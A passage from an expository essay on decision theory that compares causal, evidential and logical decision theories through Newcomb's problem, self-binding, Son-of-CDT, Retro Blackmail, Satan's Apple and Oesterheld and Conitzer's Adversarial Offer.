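Statisticians call the lesion a confounder, a factor that affects both of the things one is comparing and so makes them correlate. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes the lesion problem as relatively uncontroversial and Newcomb's as far more controversial. In 1969, Nozick asked people who take one box what difference between the medical cases and Newcomb's problem makes it right to follow dominance reasoning in the medical cases and reject it in Newcomb's problem. Many two-boxers answer that there is no such difference.

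Yudkowsky uses the bond to argue that Newcomb's problem differs from the smoking lesion problem. A CDT agent has to acknowledge the difference, since by her own calculations she should buy a device that binds her to one-box but refuse one that binds her not to smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that agents seem to lose out in the lesion problem by trying to affect the background process, and in Newcomb's problem by not trying. A smoker who falls ill may also wish she had been born with other genes, but a different way of making decisions would not have removed the lesion, whereas a two-boxer with an empty box can wish she had made decisions in a different way.

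This is only part of an answer to Nozick. It shows that an earlier act can change the common cause in Newcomb's problem, but by Wednesday she can change neither common cause, and Nozick was asking about the choice itself. Some versions of Newcomb's problem also lack the feature Yudkowsky points to. The forum post *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* matches the two kinds of case part by part, with a two-boxing gene corresponding to the gene for the illness, and finds no difference except an unstated intuition. If a predictor relied on such a gene alone, the device would be worthless even on Monday, because he would ignore it and a buyer with the gene would take one box and find it empty.

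So the value of the bond depends on what the predictor responds to. She can change the forecast by binding herself if it follows her eventual decision, however she comes to make it, but not if it follows a gene. *Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* (1987) makes a related distinction. It argues that cases of genetically influenced choice correspond to a variant in which the predictor makes the forecasts come true by interfering with the agent's decision, rather than to the standard problem. If that is right, two-boxers cannot simply apply the verdict on smoking to the standard problem.

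### Has the agent changed her mind?

An agent who buys the device on Monday and pays to have it removed on Tuesday night looks like Yudkowsky's gambler, who pays a penny to set a switch and another to set it back. The causal decision theorist replies that early and late decisions have different effects, and so assumes that two decisions are the same only if they can cause the same things. Yudkowsky holds that the timing of a decision should not affect what the agent decides if it does not affect the payoff. He has to assume that the predictor is as accurate about people who decide late as about those who decide early, which the problem grants. He also has to count money that the agent receives but did not cause to be there, and the dispute is over whether to count it.

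Schwarz takes a third position in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, which defines dynamic consistency as agreement between the plans an agent could rationally choose and the plans she could rationally carry out. By that definition, a CDT agent who knows on Monday what is coming is inconsistent, because she would choose the plan to one-box but could not rationally carry it out. But Schwarz does not think such a mismatch has to be a flaw, because an agent controls only what she does now and should treat her later acts as she would treat someone else's.

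Causal decision theorists need something like this defence, because the trouble can arise even when the predictor has finished before the agent makes any plan. In Newcomb Insurance, a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds 100 dollars if the predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing what is in the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right about her. Betting that he was right wins 25 or loses 75, and betting that he was wrong wins 75 or loses 25. Her total winnings are:

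| Plan | He predicted one-boxing | He predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet he was right | 125 | −75 |
| One box, bet he was wrong | 75 | 75 |
| Both boxes, bet he was right | 25 | 25 |
| Both boxes, bet he was wrong | 175 | −25 |

Whatever the predictor predicted, taking one box and betting that he was wrong beats taking both and betting that he was right, and taking both and betting that he was wrong beats taking one and betting that he was right. An agent choosing a whole plan by CDT would therefore never plan to bet that he was right. Yet when the bet arrives, she is confident in him and bets that he was right. If she expects to take both boxes and then make that bet, she can count on 25 dollars. She would pay up to 50 to be bound to taking one box and betting that he was wrong, which guarantees 75. The bond is valuable because it fixes both acts at once, while without it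 she can choose only one at a time. It has no effect on the predictor, who has already gone.

### The same trouble for evidential decision theory

EDT agents also pay for commitments that they later want to escape. In Newcomb's Soda, an agent gains 1,000 if, before drinking the soda, she binds herself to choose vanilla ice cream. Suppose someone offers to release her after she drinks. If accepting is as strong evidence that she drank the chocolate soda as choosing chocolate ice cream would be, she values release at 900,000 and staying bound at 101,000. She would pay up to 799,000 for release, even though it cannot change which soda she drank and she would lose the 1,000 for eating vanilla.

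An evidential decision theorist would also pay to bind herself if both of Newcomb's boxes were transparent. Once she can see what is in them, her choice is no longer evidence about the contents, so she takes both. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* gives CDT and EDT agents the same expected winnings in this version, 11,000. If they can bind themselves beforehand to take only the 1,000,000 box whenever it is full, their expected winnings rise to 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010.

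An evidential decision theorist can defend changing her plan in the soda case much as a causal decision theorist defends changing hers in Newcomb's problem. She can say that binding herself early and choosing an ice cream later are different decisions, because only the later choice is evidence about which soda she drank.

Yudkowsky wants to reject both defences, but neither of the usual ways of comparing outcomes lets him. One way is to compare what early and late deciders win on average. In Newcomb's problem, early and late one-boxers do equally well, which counts against CDT. In the soda case, however, people who bound themselves to vanilla average 501,000 and people who chose it after drinking average 101,000, so EDT's defence stands. The other way is to compare what the decisions cause. Eating vanilla adds 1,000 whenever the agent decides on it, which counts against EDT, but only an early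 decision to take one box can fill the box, so CDT's defence stands. To fault both theories, he needs another account of what depends on a decision, and logical decision theories are an attempt to supply one.

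## What would a causal decision theorist turn herself into if she could rewrite herself?

A device that makes its owner take one box settles only that choice, so a CDT agent who expects to meet many predictors and copies would do better to replace her whole way of choosing. An AI system that can edit its own code might be able to do this. Logical decision theorists call the rule she would install *Son-of-CDT*. It need not be a logical decision theory, even though followers of those theories take one box without any device, because she chooses it while still following CDT and so judges each candidate only by what installing it would cause.

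### The rule she would install

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* imagines an agent who starts out following causal decision theory and gains the ability to rewrite herself at 7am. At 9am, a predictor forecasts what she will do in Newcomb's problem. At 7am, she wants her later self to take one box if the predictor relies on an 8am scan of her brain, because her rewriting can affect what that scan shows. If he relies on a 6am scan, which she can no longer affect, she wants her later self to take both boxes. Likewise, in a prisoner's dilemma against a clone of herself, her new rule is to cooperate if the cloning happened after 7am and defect if it happened before.

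She does not have to foresee which problems she will meet. Arbital's general description is that she would follow a logical decision theory about correlations that form after 7am, and CDT about correlations that formed earlier. Soares and Fallenstein put the instruction in a form that covers every case: an agent who rewrites herself at time t should from then on do whatever would have been best according to the causal counterfactuals of time t. In Pearl's notation, she looks for the rule r with the highest

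Eₜ(U | do(install r at time t)),

where Eₜ is the expected value given her beliefs at t. The rule assigns an act to each situation she might face, and she follows it even when a fresh CDT calculation would favour a different act.

The intervention that matters is on installing the device, not on her later choice. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) formally models agents who act over many steps. In this model, a CDT agent will sign a contract to take one box if she can sign before the prediction, but not after it, and the same timing applies to buying the device. A plan also has the same causal value whether she intervenes on her next act alone or on all her future acts. This is because intervening on a future act cuts it off from its causes, so the act carries no information about an earlier prediction. To get the box filled, she must do something the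 predictor will respond to, such as signing a contract or changing her code.

### Before and after the copying

Soares and Fallenstein use a prisoner's dilemma to show how the timing of the rewriting changes a CDT agent's answer. The payoffs are the same as before: 2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 and 0 if only one defects. Events run as follows:

- Time 1: the agent may rewrite herself.
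- Time 2: someone makes a perfect copy of her.
- Time 3: she and the copy may each rewrite themselves.
- Time 4: they play each other once.

At time 1, any rule she installs will end up in both players. If she remains a CDT agent, both will defect and she will get 1. If she rewrites herself to cooperate, both will cooperate and she will get 2. A rule of cooperating with probability c, where each player randomises separately, would be worth

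2c² + 3c(1 − c) + (1 − c)² = 1 + c,

so certain cooperation is the best of these as well. (The players must be unable to tell which of them is the original. Otherwise an agent who cares only about her own payoff would prefer a rule under which the copy cooperates and the original defects, which would earn her 3.)

Now suppose that she did nothing at time 1 and considers the same change at time 3, when the copy already exists. Rewriting herself will not affect what the copy does. Let p be the probability that it will cooperate, including any chance that it rewrites itself to do so. Making herself cooperate is worth 2p, and leaving herself alone is worth 2p + 1, so she refuses the change. The copy does the same calculation and also refuses, so each of them gets 1. Even if she knows that the copy will make the same decision about rewriting as she does, she still refuses, because she uses the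 same p for both options.

Soares and Fallenstein accept that an outsider who could reprogram one player after the copying should make that player defect. The outsider's change would not affect the other player. At time 3, a CDT agent reasons about herself as if she were that outsider, even though her copy is going through the same reasoning about itself.

Her utilities are the same at both times, unlike those of the agent who expects to start caring only about money. Soares and Fallenstein trace the change to what they call her *optimization target*, the combination of her preferences and her way of working out what would happen if she acted differently. By her reckoning, rewriting herself at time 1 would change the copy's behaviour, but rewriting herself at time 3 would not. Her optimization target therefore drifts over time, and at time 1 she would pay to stop the drift. If her first chance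 to rewrite herself came at time 3, she would stop the drift from then on, so she would cooperate with copies made of her later but defect against the one that already existed.

### Why the cut-off is not a date

Both predictors in Arbital's example make their forecasts at 9am, two hours after the rewriting. Both also know about the rewriting, since anyone who understood the agent's mind at 6am could work out that she would change it at 7am, and how. Her rule distinguishes predictors by whether their information depends causally on the rewriting. A commenter on the forum essay *Can you control the past?* says that such an agent takes both boxes from a predictor who worked before she adopted her new theory, even if he could foresee that she would adopt it.

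A backup copy shows how this test differs from a cutoff date. Suppose a technician saves the agent's state at 6am and starts the saved version running at noon. The copy starts five hours after she rewrites herself, but nothing she did at 7am affected it, so she will defect against it even if it has since rewritten itself into the same kind of agent. Distance can also prevent her rewriting from affecting another agent. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two species that independently develop and adopt the same decision theory. If a member of each had to play a prisoner's dilemma with the other across the universe, and both followed Son-of-CDT, neither one's rewriting would have influenced the other, so both would defect.

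Often she would not know where a predictor got his information. With the usual prizes, she should then take one box if the chance that he used a late scan is above 1/980, the same threshold as for a buyer of the device who is unsure what day it is. An agent who follows Son-of-CDT therefore takes both boxes only when she is almost certain that the predictor's information is old. The threshold would be higher if the visible box held more money.

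The cut-off also stays at 7am if she gets a second chance to rewrite herself at 10am. An ordinary CDT agent would by then treat the 8am scan as fixed and want to take both boxes. But under her new rule, she judges everything from the standpoint of 7am, from which moving the cut-off to 10am would lose 979,000 in every problem that depends on an 8am scan. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, any further agents she creates will use the same cut-off, checking whether a predictor's knowledge of them comes causally after the first CDT agent wrote new code.

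Logical decision theorists find this ugly. Arbital compares it to a theory of evidence that follows the usual rules, except that one must believe everything Fred from accounting says. A causal decision theorist can answer that there is a reason for the exception, since 7am is when the agent first became able to influence what predictors would find in her. Whether the agent would really write the exception matters more than the complaint about simplicity.

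### The richer successor

Some people in online discussions of Son-of-CDT doubt that a CDT agent would choose a successor that still takes both boxes from some predictors. They argue that she wants the successor that will bring about the most of what she values, whether that is money or paperclips. A follower of a logical decision theory takes one box from every accurate predictor, no matter when the prediction was made, and usually finds a million dollars in it. A CDT agent who can see this, they say, would surely choose a fully logical successor.

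To test this, compare a predictor who will scan the agent after the rewriting with one who has already filled the box. Let q be the probability that the second predictor's box is full. By CDT, the possible successors are worth the following amounts in dollars:

| Successor | Scan still to come | Box already filled or left empty |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, unchanged | 11,000 | 1,000,000q + 1,000 |
| Son-of-CDT | 990,000 | 1,000,000q + 1,000 |
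| A fully logical theory | 990,000 | 1,000,000q |

If the scan is still to come, she is indifferent between son-of-CDT and the fully logical successor. If the prediction is already made, the fully logical successor is worth 1,000 less than the other two options, whatever q is. Son-of-CDT is never worse than either alternative and is better than each in one column, so she picks it if she thinks she might meet both kinds of predictor.

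Her expectations about what she will pick do not make the logical successor a better choice than Son-of-CDT. If she is about to choose the logical successor and believes that the earlier predictor foresaw this, she will raise q, but Son-of-CDT will still be 1,000 ahead, as two-boxing was in the original problem.

The objection compares 990,000 for the logical successor with 11,000 for Son-of-CDT. An EDT agent would make the same comparison, because she would treat her choice of successor as evidence about the box, but a CDT agent uses the same value of q for all three successors.

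The objectors would be right if her options were more limited. Suppose she could only keep CDT or adopt a logical theory in full. Adopting the logical theory would gain her 979,000 for each future prediction and lose her 1,000 for each one already made, so she would adopt it unless she expected at least 979 old predictions for every new one. She would also leave out the exception for old predictions if writing it cost more than the thousands it would save. And she would have no use for the exception if creating a successor made every predictor look again before filling his box, because all the predictions would then be new. But when she can write any rule at no cost and there are some predictions she can no longer influence, she does not turn herself into a logical decision theorist.

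### Retro Blackmail

In Newcomb's problem the exception seems harmless, since it only leads her to pick up a thousand dollars that are there in any case. Soares and Fallenstein designed a case called Retro Blackmail to show how much more it could cost. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI system's original source code and can use it to predict what the system will do. He also has a virus that would cause 150 million dollars of damage to the system and the same to himself. Once he releases it, the system can stop it only by paying him 100 million. He hates risk and will release the virus only if he is confident that the system will pay. The system knows all this. After he has taken the code, but before he decides, it has a chance to rewrite itself so that it will never pay. He knows this too and allows for it in his prediction.

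In ordinary blackmail of this kind, a CDT agent that saw the theft coming would rewrite itself first. Here the researcher's prediction depends on how a simulated version of the original program would use its chance to rewrite itself. The real system's rewriting has no causal effect on the simulation. Let d be the probability that the simulated version declines the change, in which case the researcher releases the virus. By CDT, the real system's expected losses, in millions, are:

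If it commits itself to refuse: 150d

If it stays as it is and pays: 100d

The change makes things worse by 50d million, so the system declines it. Soares and Fallenstein note that the system might even pay to avoid the change, depending on d. If it is sure that its simulated counterpart will decline, d is 1, and it would give up as much as 49 million to avoid a change it expects to cost 50 million. It would then pay the researcher his 100 million, for a total loss of 149 million.

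A reasoner who takes into account the logical link between the two versions gets a different answer. If the system makes the change, the simulated version does too, so the researcher sees that he would get nothing and never releases the virus. If the system doesn't make the change, he releases the virus and collects. On this calculation, the change saves 100 million.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that the system would turn down the change even if it were offered before the researcher obtained the code. The original code is fixed from the system's first moment, and later rewriting cannot alter it. Their case is therefore harder to escape than a 6am brain scan, which an agent could get around by rewriting herself at 5am.

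The result depends on his never inspecting the system's current code. Suppose he will inspect it before he decides with probability c, and that d is otherwise 1. A system that had committed itself to refuse would lose 150 million only if he didn't look, so its expected loss would be 150(1 − c) million. A system that had not committed itself would lose 100 million either way. By CDT's own standard, the system should therefore commit itself to refuse if c is above one third.

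A causal decision theorist may deny that the system reasons badly. On her view, the change does make the system 50 million worse off if the virus is coming, and its problem is that it cannot influence the researcher. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Burgess and Joyce both accept as rational the general pattern of dropping CDT for future problems and keeping it for those already under way. So Retro Blackmail does not convince CDT's defenders that the theory is wrong. It is a better argument against starting an AI system off with CDT and trusting it to find a better theory for itself. The system's programmers, unlike the system, act before the original code exists. Even a programmer who followed CDT strictly could write the system to refuse, because her code will affect what the researcher later reads.

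### A prediction from before birth

Meacham's predictor makes his forecast before the agent is born, so he has to rely on what can be known about her before she exists. For a human agent, this information is the counterpart of the original source code. She cannot rewrite herself early enough to change it, so Son-of-CDT leaves her no richer than CDT does.

An EDT agent who will face transparent boxes also has a reason to bind herself, and she can do so at any time before she sees what is in them. Even if the predictor finished work before she was born, binding herself is evidence of what it foresaw. She loses this reason once she sees the contents. A CDT agent can lose her chance much earlier, without having learned anything.

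### When the difference would matter

This would affect what an AI system does only if three conditions held. First, the system would have to choose its new rule strictly by CDT. A system that already gave some weight to logical connections might draw the line in a different place. Second, someone would need information that the rewriting did not affect, such as the original code or an old backup, and would have to predict from it both what the system would turn itself into and what the result would do. Third, that person would have to act on the old information without checking it against the current system. If every predictor who mattered inspected the current code, Son-of-CDT would take one box and refuse blackmail, just as a logical decision theorist would.

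Changing quickly offers only partial protection. Arbital suggests that no sufficiently advanced AI would keep using CDT for more than 500 milliseconds. That would leave very little time for anyone to scan it before the change, but its developers would still have the original files, and so would anyone who stole them.

Correlations between similar agents may matter more often than forecasts do, because they don't require a predictor. Arbital discusses a voter who decides whether to vote by much the same reasoning as 900 other people. They presumably reason alike because of things that happened to them long ago, so if she adopted Son-of-CDT this morning, she would treat their turnout as fixed and count the effect of only one vote, while a logical decision theorist in her place would count the effect of 901.

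## Is the need to bind oneself a fault in the theory or in the situation?

A CDT agent who buys a bond or rewrites herself into Son-of-CDT does so to stop herself from acting on her own theory. Critics take this as evidence against CDT. Its defenders blame the predictor. They argue that even a rational person may want to behave irrationally if someone pays her to, but that the behaviour is still irrational.

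### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The dispute began over money. In a dialogue from Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, Erica has taken one box and Chloe has taken both. Chloe points out that Erica would be $1,000 richer if she had taken both, whatever the predictor expected. Erica agrees, and asks, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

Gibbard and Harper answered that if a good predictor richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Joyce similarly remarks that Irene, the one-boxer, had better options. Meacham finds such answers unsatisfying because they show only that CDT is consistent. A causal decision theorist will call one-boxing irrational and the million a reward for irrationality, but an evidential decision theorist accepts neither description.

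Lewis explains why the two sides cannot agree even on the general moral. He imagines a predictor who tries to reward, in advance, an act that is irrational by EDT's standard. The predictor has to convince the agent that, if she is going to do the act, he has already rewarded it. But then doing the act would be very good news, so EDT recommends it. By her own standard, an EDT agent can never meet a predictor who openly and richly rewards irrational choices in advance, so she has no reason to accept that Newcomb's predictor is one. Bales (2018), in *Richness and rationality*, also concludes that the argument from wealth does not resolve the debate.

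Causal decision theorists' second reply is that the same argument would count against EDT. With transparent boxes, EDT agents also usually leave with a thousand dollars, while people who take one box whatever they see usually get a million. Arntzenius added a case in which CDT agents do better than EDT agents. The Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins 1 dollar or loses 2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins 2 or loses 1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win or lose it.

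A CDT agent ignores the announcement, since it does not affect the game, and backs the Yankees every time. She expects to win 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.70 dollars a game. An EDT agent backs the Red Sox whichever announcement she hears. If she hears that she will win, she prefers winning 2 dollars to winning 1, and if she hears that she will lose, she prefers losing 1 dollar to losing 2. She loses an average of 0.70 dollars a game. Over the series, the CDT agent can expect to finish 7 dollars up and the EDT agent 7 dollars down.

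So evidential decision theorists cannot say that their side generally ends up richer. Meacham notes that one could respond by ignoring wealth when judging decision theories, or by being dissatisfied with both theories. Logical decision theorists do the latter.

### Rational irrationality

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. In an example he credits to Schelling's work, an armed robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children if he refuses. Opening it would not make them safe, because the robber might well kill the whole family to get rid of witnesses. The man therefore takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He says that he loves his children and asks the robber to kill them. Threats are now useless against him, and the robber has less reason to kill him as a witness because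 he seems unlikely to note down the getaway car's number. Parfit concludes that the man was rational to take the drug, even though his actions under its influence are irrational.

If that is right, a CDT agent can buy her bond on Monday without conceding that CDT is wrong about what to do on Wednesday. The bond helps her in the same way that the drug helps the man. Burgess and Joyce can therefore accept that a rational agent may want to stop being rational.

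Yudkowsky and Soares place the fault in the theory. They expect a correct decision theory to endorse its own use, and they prefer to reserve the word "rational" for ways of deciding that the best theory endorses. If a theory implies that its followers should drop it as soon as possible, they give it credit for revealing its flaws but don't consider it a strong candidate for the correct theory. They imagine a causal decision theorist who has to hide decision theory textbooks from the people she loves, in case they learn the "correct" theory and do worse.

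The two sides want different things from a decision theory. If it is a standard for judging an act in the agent's circumstances, there is no obvious reason why being someone who meets it should be beneficial. Similarly, a large enough bribe would give someone a reason to make herself believe that seven is even, but the bribe would not be evidence that it is. Yudkowsky and Soares want a theory that people can adopt to get more of what they value, and for that purpose it is a serious defect if followers would do better with another. The bribe example also seems less apt for acts than for beliefs about arithmetic, because whether seven is even doesn't depend on what anyone wants, while decision theory is about how to get what one wants.

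### Rewarding acts and rewarding ways of deciding

No theory could endorse its own use in every situation, because someone could always punish people for following it. For example, Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that punishes an agent for not choosing in alphabetical order. Yudkowsky and Soares use a predictor who rewards people for following the alphabetical rule, and nobody would conclude from those rewards that the rule is good. A causal decision theorist can say that the success of one-boxers in Newcomb's problem is no better evidence for one-boxing.

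Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the alphabet predictor pays people for how they decide, while Newcomb's predictor pays them for what he expects them to do. Someone who predictably takes one box because her horoscope told her to will get the million, just as an EDT agent does. Informally, they call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. This excludes the demon in Newcomb's Revenge, who rewards people for what they would do in a different problem. It would also exclude a predictor who scanned the agent's brain, found that she followed CDT, and left the box empty for that reason.

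By this test, Parfit's robbery is closer to Newcomb's problem than to the alphabet case. The robber cares only whether threats will get the safe open and whether the man will go to the police, not how the man makes decisions. A man who could be relied on to ignore threats would have less need for the drug.

The definition of fairness is not yet exact. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game that punishes any player who acts as a copy of Fiona does, where Fiona is an agent who follows the theory they propose. The game penalizes players only for their acts, but Fiona always loses because she acts as her copy does. They think she should be compared with a CDT agent in a game that punishes acting like a copy of that agent, but they have no general method for turning a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another.

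A causal decision theorist can also object to the word "depends". The contents of the opaque box depend causally on what the predictor found on Tuesday, which included her way of making decisions. She can therefore say that he rewards people for the state they were in, much as the alphabet predictor does. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that agents may not choose their decision procedure, but they do choose which act it produces. This answer will persuade only those who already think the prediction depends on the act in a sense that matters for choice. The distinction between procedure and act still shows that Newcomb's predictor, unlike the alphabet predictor, does not single out one theory's followers for reward.

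### Satan's Apple

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004), by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, describes an agent who needs to bind herself although nobody predicts anything. A causal decision theorist therefore can't blame predictors for every case in which an agent needs binding.

As Meacham retells their story, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces by halving it, then halving one of the halves, and so on. He offers Eve the first piece after one minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so he has made every offer by the end of the second minute. Eve gains 1/2 from eating the first piece, 1/4 from the second and 1/2ⁿ from the nth. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from the Garden of Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Taking one piece neither affects nor is evidence about whether she will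 take the others.

Taking any one piece does not affect whether Eve is expelled, because that depends on whether she takes infinitely many of the others. Taking it therefore leaves her better off by the value of the piece, so she should take it according to both CDT and EDT. The same reasoning applies to every piece. She takes them all, gains 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, loses 10, and ends with −9, whereas refusing every piece would have left her with 0.

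If Eve could bind herself at the first offer, she could settle on taking the first 100 pieces and nothing more. That is worth 1 − 1/2¹⁰⁰, which is almost the whole apple, and she stays in the garden. (Binding herself to 101 pieces would be slightly better, and so on without end, so she has to settle for a number that is good enough.)

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne do not think Eve's theory is at fault. In their view, "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind." Meacham generalizes this into the Binding Principle, according to which counterintuitive results do not count against a decision theory if they arise only for agents who cannot bind themselves. The three do not state the principle in these words, but one of them confirmed to Meacham that he accepted it.

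The principle would protect EDT more than CDT in the argument about wealth. An EDT agent who can bind herself in time does well with the transparent boxes and in the baseball bets, so the principle excuses her failures in both. It does not excuse a CDT agent whose predictor made his forecast before she was born, because binding herself would not help. She would again have to explain why she is poorer than an EDT agent.

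### Coins and bonds

Meacham rejects the Binding Principle by comparing it with an older defence of CDT. The instability in Death in Damascus tends to disappear if the man can perform a *mixed act*, letting a chance device choose for him with probabilities he sets. Someone might therefore propose that bad results do not count against a theory if they arise only for agents who cannot perform mixed acts.

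Meacham replies that this changes the problem. A man with a suitable coin has more options than the man in the story and faces a weaker opponent, because Death must be unable to predict how the coin will land. The coin would be worth having, but it does not improve the theory's advice to a man without one. Omniscience would also be useful, but nobody thinks that this excuses a theory for giving bad advice to people who lack it.

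Likewise, to say that Eve would have been all right if she could bind herself is to say that she would have been all right in a different situation. Meacham accepts a weaker principle, that a theory is not at fault for a bad result if no decision rule could have avoided it without binding. But some rules do keep an unbound Eve in the garden. Meacham constructs one, committal decision theory, under which she follows the comprehensive strategy that had the highest expected utility given her initial beliefs and desires. She can do this without willpower and without having made any actual commitment.

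That rule has drawbacks too. It implies that the alcoholic from Meacham's earlier example should go to the bar, even though she will probably drink there. Meacham therefore counts Eve's expulsion against standard decision theory but allows that other considerations might outweigh it.

How much weight Satan's Apple deserves also depends on how seriously one takes infinite cases, because the disaster requires that no single piece ever make the difference. If Eve would be expelled for taking a thousand pieces, then after taking 999 she would lose far more than she gained by taking the next one, and she would refuse it without having to bind herself.

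A CDT agent may do worse if she can bind herself, which is a further difficulty for blaming her troubles on her inability to do so. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz changes Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance so that the agent can also toss a coin to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor can foresee that she will toss it but not how it will land. Schwarz favours a version of CDT on which an agent should choose the best of the options that still look best once she expects to choose them. If she follows this theory and makes her choices one at a time, she takes one box, bets that the predictor was right, and gets 125 dollars.

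If she could settle both choices at once, she could not stick to that plan, because once she expected to follow it, taking both boxes and betting that he was wrong would look better by 50. The only plan that still looks best when she expects to follow it is to toss the coin and bet that he was wrong. The opaque box is then as likely to be empty as full, and she can expect 75. Schwarz's explanation is that the predictor offers worse options to people who control both choices. This supports the view that some situations are unfavourable, but it does not support attributing every bad result to a lack of binding.

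### The Adversarial Offer

In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent can at least say that she did the best she could in a bad situation. She would never pay more than a thousand dollars to play, so the predictor cannot make her lose money. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for a case in which she would choose to lose money even though she could decline to play and keep what she had.

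In their Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and he cannot randomize his choice in a way she can't predict.

Whichever box he buys has a 25 per cent chance of containing money, so he can expect to lose 25 cents (0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25). An EDT agent sees this and buys nothing.

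A CDT agent uses the probabilities he has before treating his own choice as evidence. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the seller expected him to buy box 1 and box 2. Each box contains money unless she expected him to buy it, so the chances of finding money are 1 − p₁ for box 1 and 1 − p₂ for box 2. Because p₁ and p₂ cannot add up to more than 1, at least one of them is at most 1/2. To him, then, at least one box seems to have an even chance or better of containing 3 dollars, which makes buying it worth at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.50 dollars, so by CDT he should buy a box.

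He cannot avoid this by making up his mind in advance to buy nothing. If the seller's two possible mistakes are equally likely, the options have these values for him, in dollars:

| What he expects to do | Box 1 | Box 2 | Buying nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −0.25 | 1.625 | 0 |
| Buy box 2 | 1.625 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Buy nothing | 1.625 | 1.625 | 0 |

In every row, buying one of the boxes looks better to the buyer than buying nothing. Yet once he has bought a box, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty and worth less than he paid.

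Oesterheld and Conitzer also have a practical reason for thinking that the Adversarial Offer is worse for CDT than Newcomb's problem. Someone might keep to CDT because nobody is likely to offer her a million dollars for taking one box. But a seller who makes the Adversarial Offer earns an average of 25 cents from each CDT buyer, and so has a reason to look for them.

A causal decision theorist may point out that the EDT agent also does something odd. The seller probably expected her to buy nothing, so she turns down two boxes that probably contain 3 dollars each and cost only 1 dollar each. But she does keep her money, which the CDT agent could also have done by buying nothing.

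### Paying to avoid one's own choice

The Adversarial Offer produces only an expected loss, and the two theories disagree about how to calculate expectations. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a stage that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she tells the buyer that she will cancel Tuesday's offer if he pays her 20 cents. She has not tried to predict whether he will pay.

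On Monday, a CDT agent knows that he will buy one of the boxes on Tuesday, though he may not know which. He treats that purchase as he would a stranger's, and expects it to lose him 25 cents. Paying 20 cents to prevent it therefore seems to save him 5. He pays and is certain to lose 20 cents, though he could have lost nothing by refusing the offer on Monday and buying neither box on Tuesday.

Philosophers call a set of deals a *Dutch book* if the agent finds each deal acceptable but is sure to lose overall by accepting them all. Dutch book arguments usually require that the bookmaker know no more than the agent. Oesterheld and Conitzer meet this condition by having a third person make the prediction and fill the boxes. The seller, who acts as the bookmaker, never looks inside them.

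Paying on Monday is not a mistake in itself, since an EDT agent who knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday would pay too. The buyer loses money because he knows he will follow CDT on Tuesday and therefore correctly distrusts his later self.

Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate that the buyer cannot bind himself on Monday. Letting him do so would not solve the whole problem, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday and he can no longer affect it. A CDT agent who chose his whole course of action on Monday would refuse to pay the 20 cents but would bind himself to buy whichever box seemed more likely to be full. He would avoid the sure loss but still face an expected loss of 25 cents. He would bind himself to buy nothing only if he could choose before the seller made her prediction. The Binding Principle might therefore excuse the sure loss in the Dutch book, but it doesn't excuse the expected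 loss in the original offer for anyone who hears of the offer after the prediction.

### How causal decision theorists can answer

The seller only needs to predict the buyer's choice better than chance, which weakens the objection a causal decision theorist might raise that nobody could predict a CDT agent well enough to run the scheme. If she is right 60 per cent of the time, she can put 2.25 dollars in the boxes instead of 3. A CDT buyer will still value some box at 12.5 cents or more above its price, and will lose an average of 10 cents by buying it. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that predicts people's moves in rock-paper-scissors and had won 61 per cent more often than it had lost over about 2.2 million rounds. Anyone with the source code of a deterministic computer program could predict its choices even more easily.

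An unpredictable coin would help the buyer, since he would find money half the time. But CDT never ranks tossing the coin above both of the options of picking a particular box, so he can follow the theory without tossing it. The seller can also empty the boxes if she sees him toss a coin.

Another reply is that CDT was never meant for such cases, so failing them does not show a fault in the theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer expect few decision theorists to say this, because the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT at its best. Even if the reply were right, people would still need a theory for agents whose choices others can predict.

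A causal decision theorist could instead defend the payment on Monday as she defends the bond in Newcomb's problem, by saying that early and late choices have different effects. In Newcomb's problem, the agent loses her causal influence over the box at a definite moment between the two choices. This defense is harder to maintain in the opt-out case, because the prediction comes before both choices and nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer sees the matter differently on the two days only because he treats his present choice differently from his later one. Schwarz's point that an agent controls only his present act explains how the loss arises, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks that a good theory should not lead to sure losses.

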